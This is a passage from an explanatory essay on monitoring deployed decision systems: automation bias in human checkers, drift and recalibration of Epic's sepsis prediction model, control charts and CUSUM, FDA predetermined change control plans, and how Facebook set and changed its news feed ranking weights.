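Greater vigilance would hardly raise the share of flags that are real. Even if the checker caught every fault, that share would rise only to 4.8 percent. For half of the flags to be real at the original catch rate, the checker would have to mistakenly flag fewer than 1 in 1,400 good outputs. A second test that clears good outputs with little effort would help more than a more alert checker. So would sending people only the outputs most likely to be faulty, as long as the selection method doesn't overlook the same faults.

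### What improves detection

The largest improvement in these experiments came from varying the computer's reliability, but it is hard to see how to use this, because nobody wants an autopilot that performs worse for ten minutes in every twenty to keep the pilot alert. The evidence also comes from small laboratory experiments with a computer that missed at least one fault in eight. Parasuraman and colleagues thought complacency could be a problem at 99 percent reliability too, but did not test that.

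An operator could plant test faults among the system's outputs without changing the system itself. The one clear use of these faults is to measure what share a checker catches. In the example above, nobody would know about the 30 faults that the checker missed. But if the operator planted 1,000 known faults and the checker caught 700, the operator would know the catch rate to within about three percentage points, provided the planted faults resembled the real ones.

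It is less clear whether planted faults also keep people alert. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited an experiment in which people with a computer aid did worse because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In the flight simulator, people with seven faults to find did no better than people with two, which is another reason for doubt. If planted faults do help, it may be because they come irregularly, not because there are more of them.

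To keep manual skills from fading, Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, training on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted the training to teach general strategies. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice on the job. Her advice is reasonable, but practice alone may not be enough. In the Polish study, doctors did almost half of their examinations without AI in the second period, and their unassisted detection rate was still lower than before.

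Better displays have had mixed results. Bainbridge proposed showing target values next to actual ones on screens, but noted that an operator who expects no failure will not look at them. In experiments with students and professional pilots, automation bias persisted despite improved displays, instructions to verify the computer's output and a second crew member, but training students about automation bias reduced their omission errors.

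Another approach is to leave part of the task to the person. In a flight simulation in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), the computer either handled targets completely or only found and identified them, and the pilot decided when to fire. Pilots who kept that decision responded faster on a separate monitoring task. Endsley and Kiris's result also supports this approach. But *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* notes that only a few studies have systematically compared degrees of automation, with somewhat mixed results.

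### Noticing a slow trend

Nearly all of these experiments test whether people notice a single event, such as a pointer that jumps or an instruction that contradicts the gauges. But drift is often gradual. The Patriot's range gate, for example, moved by about seven metres an hour, and each hour would have looked like the one before.

Automatic control can also hide a gradual failure. If a boiler slowly loses power, a thermostat keeps it on for longer and longer, and the room stays at 20 degrees until the boiler can no longer produce enough heat. Bainbridge described this as the controller "camouflaging" the fault. She wanted automatic systems to monitor their own variables for unusual changes, and to fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse.

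The 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues contains a rare test of slower changes. While the computer controlled a task, the experimenters introduced small departures from its normal behaviour and later asked participants what they had noticed. People reported half of the slow drifts in steering, 40 percent of the cases in which the computer responded to the meters more slowly than usual, and a quarter of those in which it switched off a fuel pump late. Only six people supervised each task. The changes all took place within ten-minute periods, so the results provide little evidence about changes that take weeks.

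A person who judges outputs one by one for weeks may still be unable to detect the change. Suppose the fault rate in the illustrative example doubles, to 2 in 1,000. The checker's flags rise from about 10.3 a day to about 10.7, while chance alone moves the daily count up or down by about three. Someone who only counted flags would need about a year to be reasonably sure that anything had changed. If someone investigated every flag and recorded the result, confirmed faults would rise from about 10 a month to about 21, and the change would probably be visible within a month or two.

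## Hospital risk scores and statistical monitoring

Hospitals keep records that can reveal slow changes, and many use software that turns these records into a *risk score*, an estimate of how likely a patient is to develop a particular condition. Some of the most widely used scores are for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't recognize sepsis while it is developing.

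Epic Systems, an American company that sells patient-record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). It was meant to warn staff early enough for them to act. The model adds up weighted measurements from the patient's record and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100, which it recalculates every 15 minutes. The software alerts staff when the score exceeds a certain level. Epic based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

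### Warnings that came after the doctors had acted

Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or 7 percent. With the alert set at a score of 6, the results were:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
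| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The software raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays but missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases. About one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis, and doctors had promptly given most of those patients antibiotics anyway. The software flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

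The researchers also measured how well the score ranked patients, using the usual measure, the *area under the curve* (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the difference to what Epic had trained the model to predict. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. So the model learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a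 clinician had intervened. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was mistaken, but he thought its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to a hospital or a patient.

The model's measured performance depends heavily on when its predictions are made. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that, across 77,000 patients, the model ranked patients correctly 87 percent of the time, but only when the researchers counted predictions from every stage of the hospital stay. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports that in two county emergency departments in 2023, the model caught 14.7 percent of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of 0 minutes.

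Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives an AUC range of 0.47 to 0.83 in earlier external tests. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

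The Michigan result is hard to call drift, since nothing suggests that the model ever worked better there. The gap probably existed from the first day, so a hospital that monitored the model only for changes would not have found it.

### April 2020

Then COVID-19 changed who was in the hospital. Three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, Michigan's hospital switched off the sepsis alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and 23 other hospitals. From three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the number of patients in these hospitals fell by 35 percent, from 10,159 to 6,634, while the number of alerts a day rose by 43 percent, from 953 to 1,363.

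Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left sicker patients in the beds, but this can explain only part of the change. Even if none of the patients who stayed away would have set off an alert, the share of patients with alerts would have risen only from 9 to 14 percent. It rose to 21 percent, and there were 410 more alerts a day, an increase that cancelling operations cannot cause. The new patients must have set off alerts much more often than the ones they replaced.

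It is less certain whether those alerts were wrong. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) calls them spurious and explains that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of these researchers chaired the committee that turned the model off. Wong and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy, and noted that even accurate alerts can disrupt an overstretched hospital. They also pointed out that many hospitals' procedures for responding to an alert assume a bacterial infection, whereas COVID-19 is viral.

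Switching off the alerts was an output fix, since the model stayed the same. Patients probably lost little benefit. On the 2018–2019 figures, the alerts had identified only about 17 patients a month whom doctors had not treated promptly, and nobody knows how many of those the alerts helped. Michigan must have turned the alerts back on at some point, because Wong and colleagues' 2026 study reports that all four health systems in the study used version 1 for alerts until they installed version 2, which Michigan did in November 2024.

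### Different patients or a different disease

Statisticians distinguish two changes that can each cause a sharp rise in alerts, and COVID-19 probably caused both. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the link between inputs and outcomes does not. Suppose that 10 percent of patients with a high fever and a fast pulse have sepsis. If twice as many such patients arrive, the number of alerts will double, but each score will be as accurate as before. In *concept drift*, the link itself changes. If a new virus also causes a high fever and a fast pulse, perhaps only 3 percent of those patients now have sepsis, and a score of 10 percent is too high even though the readings look the same.

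A hospital can detect a change in the inputs without knowing any outcomes. A common method is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two sets of readings, such as last year's temperatures and this month's. For every possible temperature, it compares the share of patients below that temperature in each set, and it checks whether the largest difference is bigger than chance would usually produce. If a hospital monitors 34 measurements, each with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, one or two will on average seem to have changed even when none has. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5 percent by 34, so each test must meet a much stricter standard.

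Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, tested a drift score on sepsis data from two hospitals. The score runs from 0 to 1 and appears to be the share of the 34 measurements that have shifted. They drew each batch of patients from either the hospital that supplied the reference data or the other one, and checked whether the score distinguished the two. It did so with an AUC of 0.82 for batches of 25 patients, and perfectly for batches of 100 or more. At the alarm level they had chosen beforehand, there were no false alarms, and batches of 500 or more from the second hospital always set off the alarm.

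Two hospitals differ in many ways at once, so this is an easier test than a slow change within one hospital. The method also cannot detect concept drift, as Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge. Someone has to compare predictions with outcomes to detect it.

### Ranking and calibration

The two things to compare are *discrimination*, which is how well a model ranks patients, as measured by the AUC, and *calibration*, which is whether the predicted risks match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20 percent develop sepsis. A model that halves every risk still ranks patients in the same order and has the same AUC, but a hospital that alerts staff at 20 percent will now miss everyone whose risk is between 20 and 40 percent.

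In an extreme example, Afdideh and colleagues deliberately retrained their sepsis model on 25,000 corrupted records. The share of sepsis cases it caught fell from 82 to 43 percent, but the AUC fell only from 0.919 to 0.912, so anyone monitoring the AUC alone would have missed the problem.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

Even a stable model's performance varies from week to week, so monitoring requires a rule for deciding when a bad week is more than normal variation. Walter Shewhart, an engineer who worked on telephone equipment, devised the *control chart* in the 1920s. It plots a measurement over time with a limit on either side of the average, usually three standard deviations away (a standard deviation measures how much the values normally vary). A point outside the limits is a reason to look for a cause.

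Wong and colleagues' alert counts are enough to draw a control chart. Over the eight weeks before the week of the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients with an alert averaged 9.0 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points. The upper limit, three standard deviations above the mean, is therefore 10.3 percent.

| Weeks after first COVID-19 case | Patients | Alerts a day | Share with an alert |
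|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |

The share crossed the limit after one week, when the number of alerts was still slightly below its earlier average. Michigan's nurses got the alerts switched off two to three weeks later. This chart pools 24 hospitals, so a single hospital's would have been noisier, and the right measurement is easy to pick in hindsight. Still, the chart can be made without data on patient outcomes and with very little arithmetic.

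Control charts are good at detecting jumps but slow to detect small, lasting changes. The British statistician E. S. Page proposed the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, in 1954 to detect those smaller changes. It keeps a running total of departures from what was expected, so small departures in the same direction add up.

Suppose a hospital adds up its patients' predicted risks and expects 50 sepsis cases a week. The weekly count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 7, so a control chart would have its upper limit at 71. The true average then rises to 57, so the model now underestimates the risk. Each week, the CUSUM adds the number of cases above 50, minus an allowance of 3.5 for noise, to a running total that never goes below zero. It signals when the total reaches 35.

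| Week | Cases | Added to the total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 52 | −1.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 61 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 55 | 1.5 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 63 | 9.5 | 21.5 |
| 6 | 57 | 3.5 | 25.0 |
| 7 | 60 | 6.5 | 31.5 |
| 8 | 54 | 0.5 | 32.0 |
| 9 | 62 | 8.5 | 40.5 |

No single week comes near 71, but the CUSUM signals in week 9. The CUSUM would take about 10 weeks on average to detect a change of this size, compared with about 40 for the control chart. Each would raise a false alarm less than once in ten years.

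### Outcomes that come late or not at all

The CUSUM example assumes that the hospital knows at the end of each week who had sepsis. But doctors may not be certain until later, and billing records arrive later still. If outcomes take a month to arrive, a change that takes 10 weeks to detect will have been going on for more than three months before anyone notices. In the meantime, a hospital can monitor the inputs and the share of patients with alerts, and listen to its nurses.

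Some outcomes are never recorded. Wong and colleagues (2026) applied the standard Sepsis-3 definition by looking for patients who had organ damage, a laboratory culture and antibiotics. A patient with sepsis whom nobody tested or treated does not count as a case, so a model's measured performance does not fall when it also misses that patient.

Other cases are left out because the model has no usable score for them. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored version 2's scores from a patient's first hour if there was no blood count yet. At Michigan, this excluded 30 percent of the patients with sepsis. The researchers then set the alert level to catch 60 percent of the remaining cases, which is only about 42 percent of all sepsis cases.

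### The harm in correcting noise

It may seem safer to correct a model after every disappointing result than to wait for a chart to signal. If the process is stable, this makes matters worse. Let the target be zero, let *x<sub>t</sub>* be the setting at time *t*, and let each result be *y<sub>t</sub>* = *x<sub>t</sub>* + *e<sub>t</sub>*, where the errors *e<sub>t</sub>* are independent and have variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation). The operator moves the setting by the size of the last error, in the opposite direction:

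*x<sub>t+1</sub>* = *x<sub>t</sub>* − *y<sub>t</sub>* = −*e<sub>t</sub>*, so *y<sub>t+1</sub>* = *e<sub>t+1</sub>* − *e<sub>t</sub>*

Var(*y<sub>t+1</sub>*) = σ² + σ² = 2σ²

Leaving the setting alone would have kept the variance at σ². Each correction carries the last error into the next result, where it adds to the new error. In the sepsis example, a hospital that shifted its predictions every Monday by the previous week's excess would raise the standard deviation of its weekly error from 7 to about 10.

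Smaller corrections add less variance. If the operator corrects only a fraction λ of each error, the variance settles at 2σ²/(2 − λ). With λ at one fifth, it rises by 11 percent, compared with 100 percent under full correction. But the model then responds more slowly to real changes, and about a tenth of a sudden shift remains after 10 corrections. Frequent correction can be right if the process itself wanders, so that one week's error carries over into the next. A control chart or CUSUM is meant to show which situation the hospital is in before anyone adjusts the model.

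### Recalibrating, retraining and redesigning

Once the hospital knows that something real has changed, it can choose between three repairs. *Recalibration* changes how scores translate into risks, in the simplest case by adding the same amount to every patient's total. It requires estimating only one or two numbers, so a modest set of outcomes is enough. *Retraining* fits all the weights again, which takes more data and adds more noise to the model if the data are too few. *Redesign* changes the inputs, the outcome the model predicts, or how staff use the model. The first two are model updates, whereas redesign can involve a goal change or an assumption change.

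Finlayson and colleagues match these repairs to causes. If a disease becomes more or less common, they suggest recalibrating the model first. If a hospital adopts a new treatment or diagnostic coding system, they suggest retraining. New clinical habits may require redesigning the model, for instance by redefining an input. For a new disease, they suggest temporarily switching the model off or retraining it, depending on the cause.

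The best-known study of calibration drift suggests that when a model still ranks patients well, adjusting its risk estimates may be enough. Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models from 2003 admissions to American veterans' hospitals and followed them for nine years. All seven kept ranking patients about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated the risk of kidney injury, largely because the condition had become less common. The overestimates grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and neural network models.

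But this kind of recalibration doesn't change how patients are ranked, so it could not have improved an AUC of 0.63. Retraining on the same billing records would have taught the model the same patterns again. Epic redesigned the model instead. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, version 2 came out in November 2022, predicts sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition, and trains on each hospital's own patients. It also replaces the weighted sum with a large set of decision trees.

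Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, with version 1 running silently in the background. Version 2's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. It fell slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90, when they counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. With the alert threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of the patients version 2 flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for version 1.

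Despite the improvement, staff would still have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours, and people soon stop paying attention to alerts like that. Performance also still varies by hospital. The score that caught 60 percent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's alert level could miss many more patients than it expected. Epic changed the outcome, the method and the local training together, so the study can't show which change helped most. In August 2025, Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations were still on version 1.

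### When treatment hides the risk

Retraining has a less obvious problem, which gets worse the more useful the model is. Suppose that 1,000 patients have similar readings and that 200 of them will develop sepsis unless they get early treatment. The model correctly puts their risk at 20 percent. The hospital alerts staff at 15 percent, so staff treat all 1,000 early. Treatment prevents half of the cases, so the records show only 100. A model retrained on those records will put the risk for the next 1,000 similar patients at 10 percent. That is below the alert level, so nobody treats them early, and 200 develop sepsis.

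The model has failed to distinguish patients who were never in much danger from patients whom the staff saved. A CUSUM would have the same problem: if the model predicted 200 cases and only 100 occurred, the CUSUM would indicate a fault in the model even if staff had prevented the others.

Vaid and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, simulated this using 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two American health systems. They varied how often doctors acted on a model's predictions and how well the treatment worked. They then retrained a model for predicting deaths once on the records its own use had altered. With the alert level set to catch 90 percent of deaths, the model's specificity (the share of survivors it does not flag) fell by 9 to 39 percent. Using one model could also spoil the data for building another.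 A model for predicting deaths lost 8 to 15 percent of its specificity if the researchers built it after a model for kidney injury had come into use. These are simulations, and the size of the loss depends on how doctors respond, but the mechanism requires only that the predictions lead to treatment that works.

Alerts can also distort the records in the opposite direction. If an alert leads a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, a patient with organ damage from another cause may count as a sepsis case, and the alert will seem correct. Wong and colleagues accept that this could have inflated version 2's results. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after hospitals installed version 2, which is reassuring. But those hospitals had already used version 1 for alerts, so the comparison provides little evidence about hospitals that had no alerts.

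The cleanest solution is to withhold alerts for a random group of patients and compare the results, but few hospitals would agree to that for a life-threatening condition. Running a model silently before launch gives one set of records unaffected by its alerts. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions silently at once, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital should at least record which patients had an alert and what the staff did about it, so that whoever retrains the model can try to adjust for the treatment. The adjustment may still be incomplete, because doctors treat the patients who worry them most, often for reasons that are not in the record.

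### Updates approved in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Manufacturers generally have to make a further submission to change a device already on the market, which discourages frequent updates. In 2019 the agency proposed letting them describe future updates in the original application, and a 2022 law authorised this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

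Once the FDA has authorised a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without asking again. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan should describe the planned changes, the method for developing, testing and installing them, and their benefits and risks. The agency issued the current version of this guidance, which has the same title, in August 2025. The guidance is not legally binding.

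*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, made in this way. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on patients whose data the developers had not used for training. It also had to do no worse than the original in patient subgroups.

The plans are narrow by design. Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025) notes that the FDA recommends a limited number of specific modifications per plan. A manufacturer that departs from its plan needs a new submission, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025). *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a plan gives no general permission for a device to keep learning by itself or to serve new purposes.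 A plan also covers only changes that the manufacturer could foresee, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. For example, a plan from 2018 might have allowed yearly retraining of a sepsis model, but it is very unlikely to have covered changes in response to a coronavirus.

People also have much left to decide. Afdideh and colleagues complain that the rules don't specify which measurements should trigger an update or a return to the old version, how much deterioration is acceptable, or how to test for drift. Their own system applies fixed thresholds, sends some updates to clinicians for review, and raises a separate alarm if the version in use seems unsafe. But they call those thresholds illustrative and say that in real use someone would have to set them by analysing the hazards. The software also can't determine whether billed sepsis is the right thing to predict.

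The FDA also cannot rely on its database of adverse events to detect drift. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 reports on AI devices, which found that a gradual loss of accuracy does not count as an adverse event. It may be impossible to trace any one patient's harm to that loss.

Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, looked at 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4 percent) had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers thought this was a missed opportunity and did not know why so few manufacturers used the plans.

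The rules were still changing in 2026. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, asking among other things how to monitor them after sale. The paper had drawn more than 500 comments by November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of regulators also finalised principles for countries that want to adopt change control plans. The FDA's priorities for the year included final guidance on such plans for medical devices in general. At the same time, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the agency was relaxing its oversight of software whose recommendations clinicians can check. Where the FDA does not review a risk score, the hospital and the vendor have to decide when to update it and who watches for drift in the meantime.

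## Facebook's news feed and the weights behind its ranking, 2018 to 2021

Hospitals and software vendors at least agree on what a sepsis score is for. Facebook wanted several things from its news feed, and its researchers and executives disagreed about how to balance them.

The news feed is the list of posts that people see when they open Facebook, which software picks and orders for each user. In January 2018 the company, now called Meta, changed what this software favoured. In *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018), Adam Mosseri, then head of the feed, announced that the feed would put posts from friends and family ahead of public ones and favour posts that start conversations. Facebook called its new measure *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that talking to people on Facebook was better for users than passively watching videos.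 He expected people to spend less time on the site but get more out of it.

Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked internal documents in 2021 that reveal a second motive. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in The Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, and that staff feared users might eventually leave. The two aims are compatible as long as the posts that get people talking are also good for them.

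### How a post gets its score

Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*, describe how the ranking works. More than 1,000 posts could appear in a typical user's feed. A simple model cuts these to about 500, and more powerful models then predict how likely the user is to like each post, comment on it and so on. The software combines the predictions into one score and sorts the posts by it, with some later adjustments for variety. In simplified form:

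score = *w*<sub>1</sub> × P(like) + *w*<sub>2</sub> × P(reaction) + *w*<sub>3</sub> × P(comment) + …

Each P is a predicted probability, and each *w* is a weight staff chose. Retraining the prediction models would be a model update, but changing the weights changes the system's goal, because they determine what the software optimizes for.

Staff had just over a month to choose the first MSI weights, according to a December 2017 internal note described in Metz's CNN Business article *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. A like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", and a reshare with no added text were each worth 5. A comment, message or reshare of more than a few words was worth 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people interacting were connected only through a shared group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

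To set these weights, staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful, and used experiments to predict how many more posts people would write if they got more likes or comments. Many of those surveyed put a low value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with a sentence attached earned 30 points. The weights also gave a long insult the same score as a long compliment. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society noted that the document does not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

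Suppose a user has two unseen posts from close friends, a photo of a puppy and an article about a politician. The probabilities in this example are invented, but the weights are the ones Facebook used in early 2018.

| Predicted response | Weight | Puppy photo | Political article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 40% → 0.40 | 10% → 0.10 |
| "Love" reaction | 5 | 4% → 0.20 | 1% → 0.05 |
| "Angry" reaction | 5 | 0% → 0.00 | 10% → 0.50 |
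| Long comment | 30 | 2% → 0.60 | 3% → 0.90 |
| Score | | 1.20 | 1.55 |

The article ranks first. If staff cut the weight on anger to zero and change nothing else, the article's score falls to 1.05 and the photo overtakes it. But most of the article's points come from comments. If the chance of a comment were 4 percent instead of 3, the article would score 1.35 and still rank first with the anger weight at zero.

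### Writing for the score

Facebook's own tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. A later internal note also credited it with higher revenue. In *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, written in 2021, Zuckerberg argued that Facebook made the change knowing people would spend less time on the site, and that a company that put profit first would not have done so. Hagey and Horwitz confirm that time on the platform fell, although Metz reports that time on the feed rose. These may both be true, since the feed is only part of the platform. But if revenue rose, Facebook sacrificed little by making the change.

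The first signs of trouble came in surveys that Facebook repeated during the summer of 2018, in which many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking favoured divisive posts. One BuzzFeed list, about things white people say, had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care did not spread well.

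BuzzFeed had lost traffic and had an interest in blaming the ranking, but a Facebook researcher found support for its complaint. In November 2018 the researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on the posts were more negative. The researcher saw the same pattern when looking at 13 other popular publishers and sites. These findings show that publishers had a reason to provoke people, but they don't isolate the effect of the new weights, because a controversial story may attract both clicks and angry comments under any ranking.

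Political parties were responding to the same incentive. In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The parties were admitting to something unflattering and knew why they had changed their posts, though politicians may prefer to blame Facebook for their own choices. Their behaviour also made the weights less reliable over time, because a weight that suited the posts of 2017 could work badly on posts that people wrote to score well.

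In 2019, data scientists also found that "angry" reactions were much more frequent on political and health posts containing misinformation, abuse or low-quality news, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) in The Washington Post. The magazine Reason objected that "love" carried the same extra weight and that people used it far more. Users clicked "love" about 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times.

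That is a fair objection to the idea that Facebook's formula mainly rewarded anger, but the ratio of "love" to "angry" reactions was very different in politics. Pew Research Center (2020) found that in July 2020 "love" made up about 8 percent of the reactions to posts by members of the US Congress, and "angry" about 6 percent. The weight on anger therefore probably mattered little for most family photos and much more for political posts. Pew also found that the share of "love" on these political posts had grown since 2016, which does not fit a simple story of steadily growing anger on Facebook.

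Facebook's public replies mostly addressed the larger accusation that it had divided society. *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff, argued that American polarization began decades before social media and that polarization had fallen in several countries where social media use is high. This is a reasonable answer to that accusation, but the researchers made the narrower claim that the ranking rewarded divisive posts and that publishers and parties were making more of them. The memo partly accepted this claim, acknowledging that the change made people more likely to see posts from a relative or old classmate with extreme views.

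A study of Twitter provides independent evidence that this kind of ranking favours hostile posts. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the posts chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking with those in a feed that showed the newest posts first. The ranking amplified emotional posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political posts the ranking chose for them. Twitter and Facebook used different weights, so the experiment can't show how large the effect was on Facebook.

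### Cutting a post's score

Facebook's *integrity* teams worked to reduce harmful content. One of their main tools was *demotion*, in which software identified a post as probably harmful and lowered its score, often by half. This was an output fix, because it didn't change the weights that had given the post its high score.

In 2019 a data scientist discovered that post scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached as much as a billion, and a post with that score could lose half of it and still appear at the top of the feed. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. A cap on scores would have solved this problem, but demotion also depends on recognising harmful posts. According to Facebook's internal post *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, fact-checkers and automatic classifiers left many gaps in countries at risk of violence.

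The team therefore proposed a one-month test of three measures that don't depend on what a post says. The first would slow down posts that were moving quickly from one resharer to the next. The second would demote posts that had already been through at least two reshares. The third would remove one of the weights on resharing. The team thought these measures were easier to defend than judgments about individual posts. Facebook had already used the second in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, where staff thought it reduced inflammatory content.

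Output fixes also had some effect elsewhere. When Facebook experimentally switched off safety measures for some users, those users saw more misinformation and more low-quality posts, though it is unclear how much demotion had contributed to the measures' effect. In April 2019 the company began to demote posts with an unusually high share of angry reactions, but the leaked documents do not clearly show where it did so or what happened. Merrill and Oremus give no figure for the effect of demotion on users' activity.

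Even removing posts may not reduce the total attention that harmful content receives. In *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues studied Facebook's removal of vaccine misinformation during the pandemic. Facebook removed some antivaccine content, along with some provaccine content, but overall engagement with antivaccine content did not fall.

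Facebook was fairly willing to demote posts, probably because it could target a narrow class of them without questioning the score itself. It could also easily stop demoting them. In 2025, Meta turned off the system that had limited the spread of likely misinformation in the United States, according to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*.

### Changing the weights

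Facebook took about three years to reduce the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. In 2018 it cut the weight of every emoji reaction from 5 points to 4. In July 2019 staff began to circulate a proposal to give several of them, including "angry", no more weight than a like, or none at all. Facebook dropped the plan at the last minute. An employee later explained that "the voice of caution won out" because the company did not want to distinguish between emotions. Some staff had made a serious argument for caution, pointing out that posts that make people angry may be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

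In 2020 Facebook cut every reaction to 1.5 points. That September it set "angry" to zero and "love" and "sad" to 2. The company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Merrill and Oremus do not say how large the improvement was, and some of it may have come from other changes Facebook made around the same time, such as no longer counting one-character comments.

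It makes sense that the cut did so little harm. Angry reactions were fewer than 1 in 100 of the likes and reactions people clicked, so the weight hardly mattered for most posts. The result is therefore not evidence that changing the weights on comments or reshares would have done as little harm.

Facebook was more hesitant about a weight it called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. In tests, reducing this weight for political and health posts led to less false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed doing the same for other posts. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but did not think the company could "go broad". She wrote, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff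 with MSI impact."

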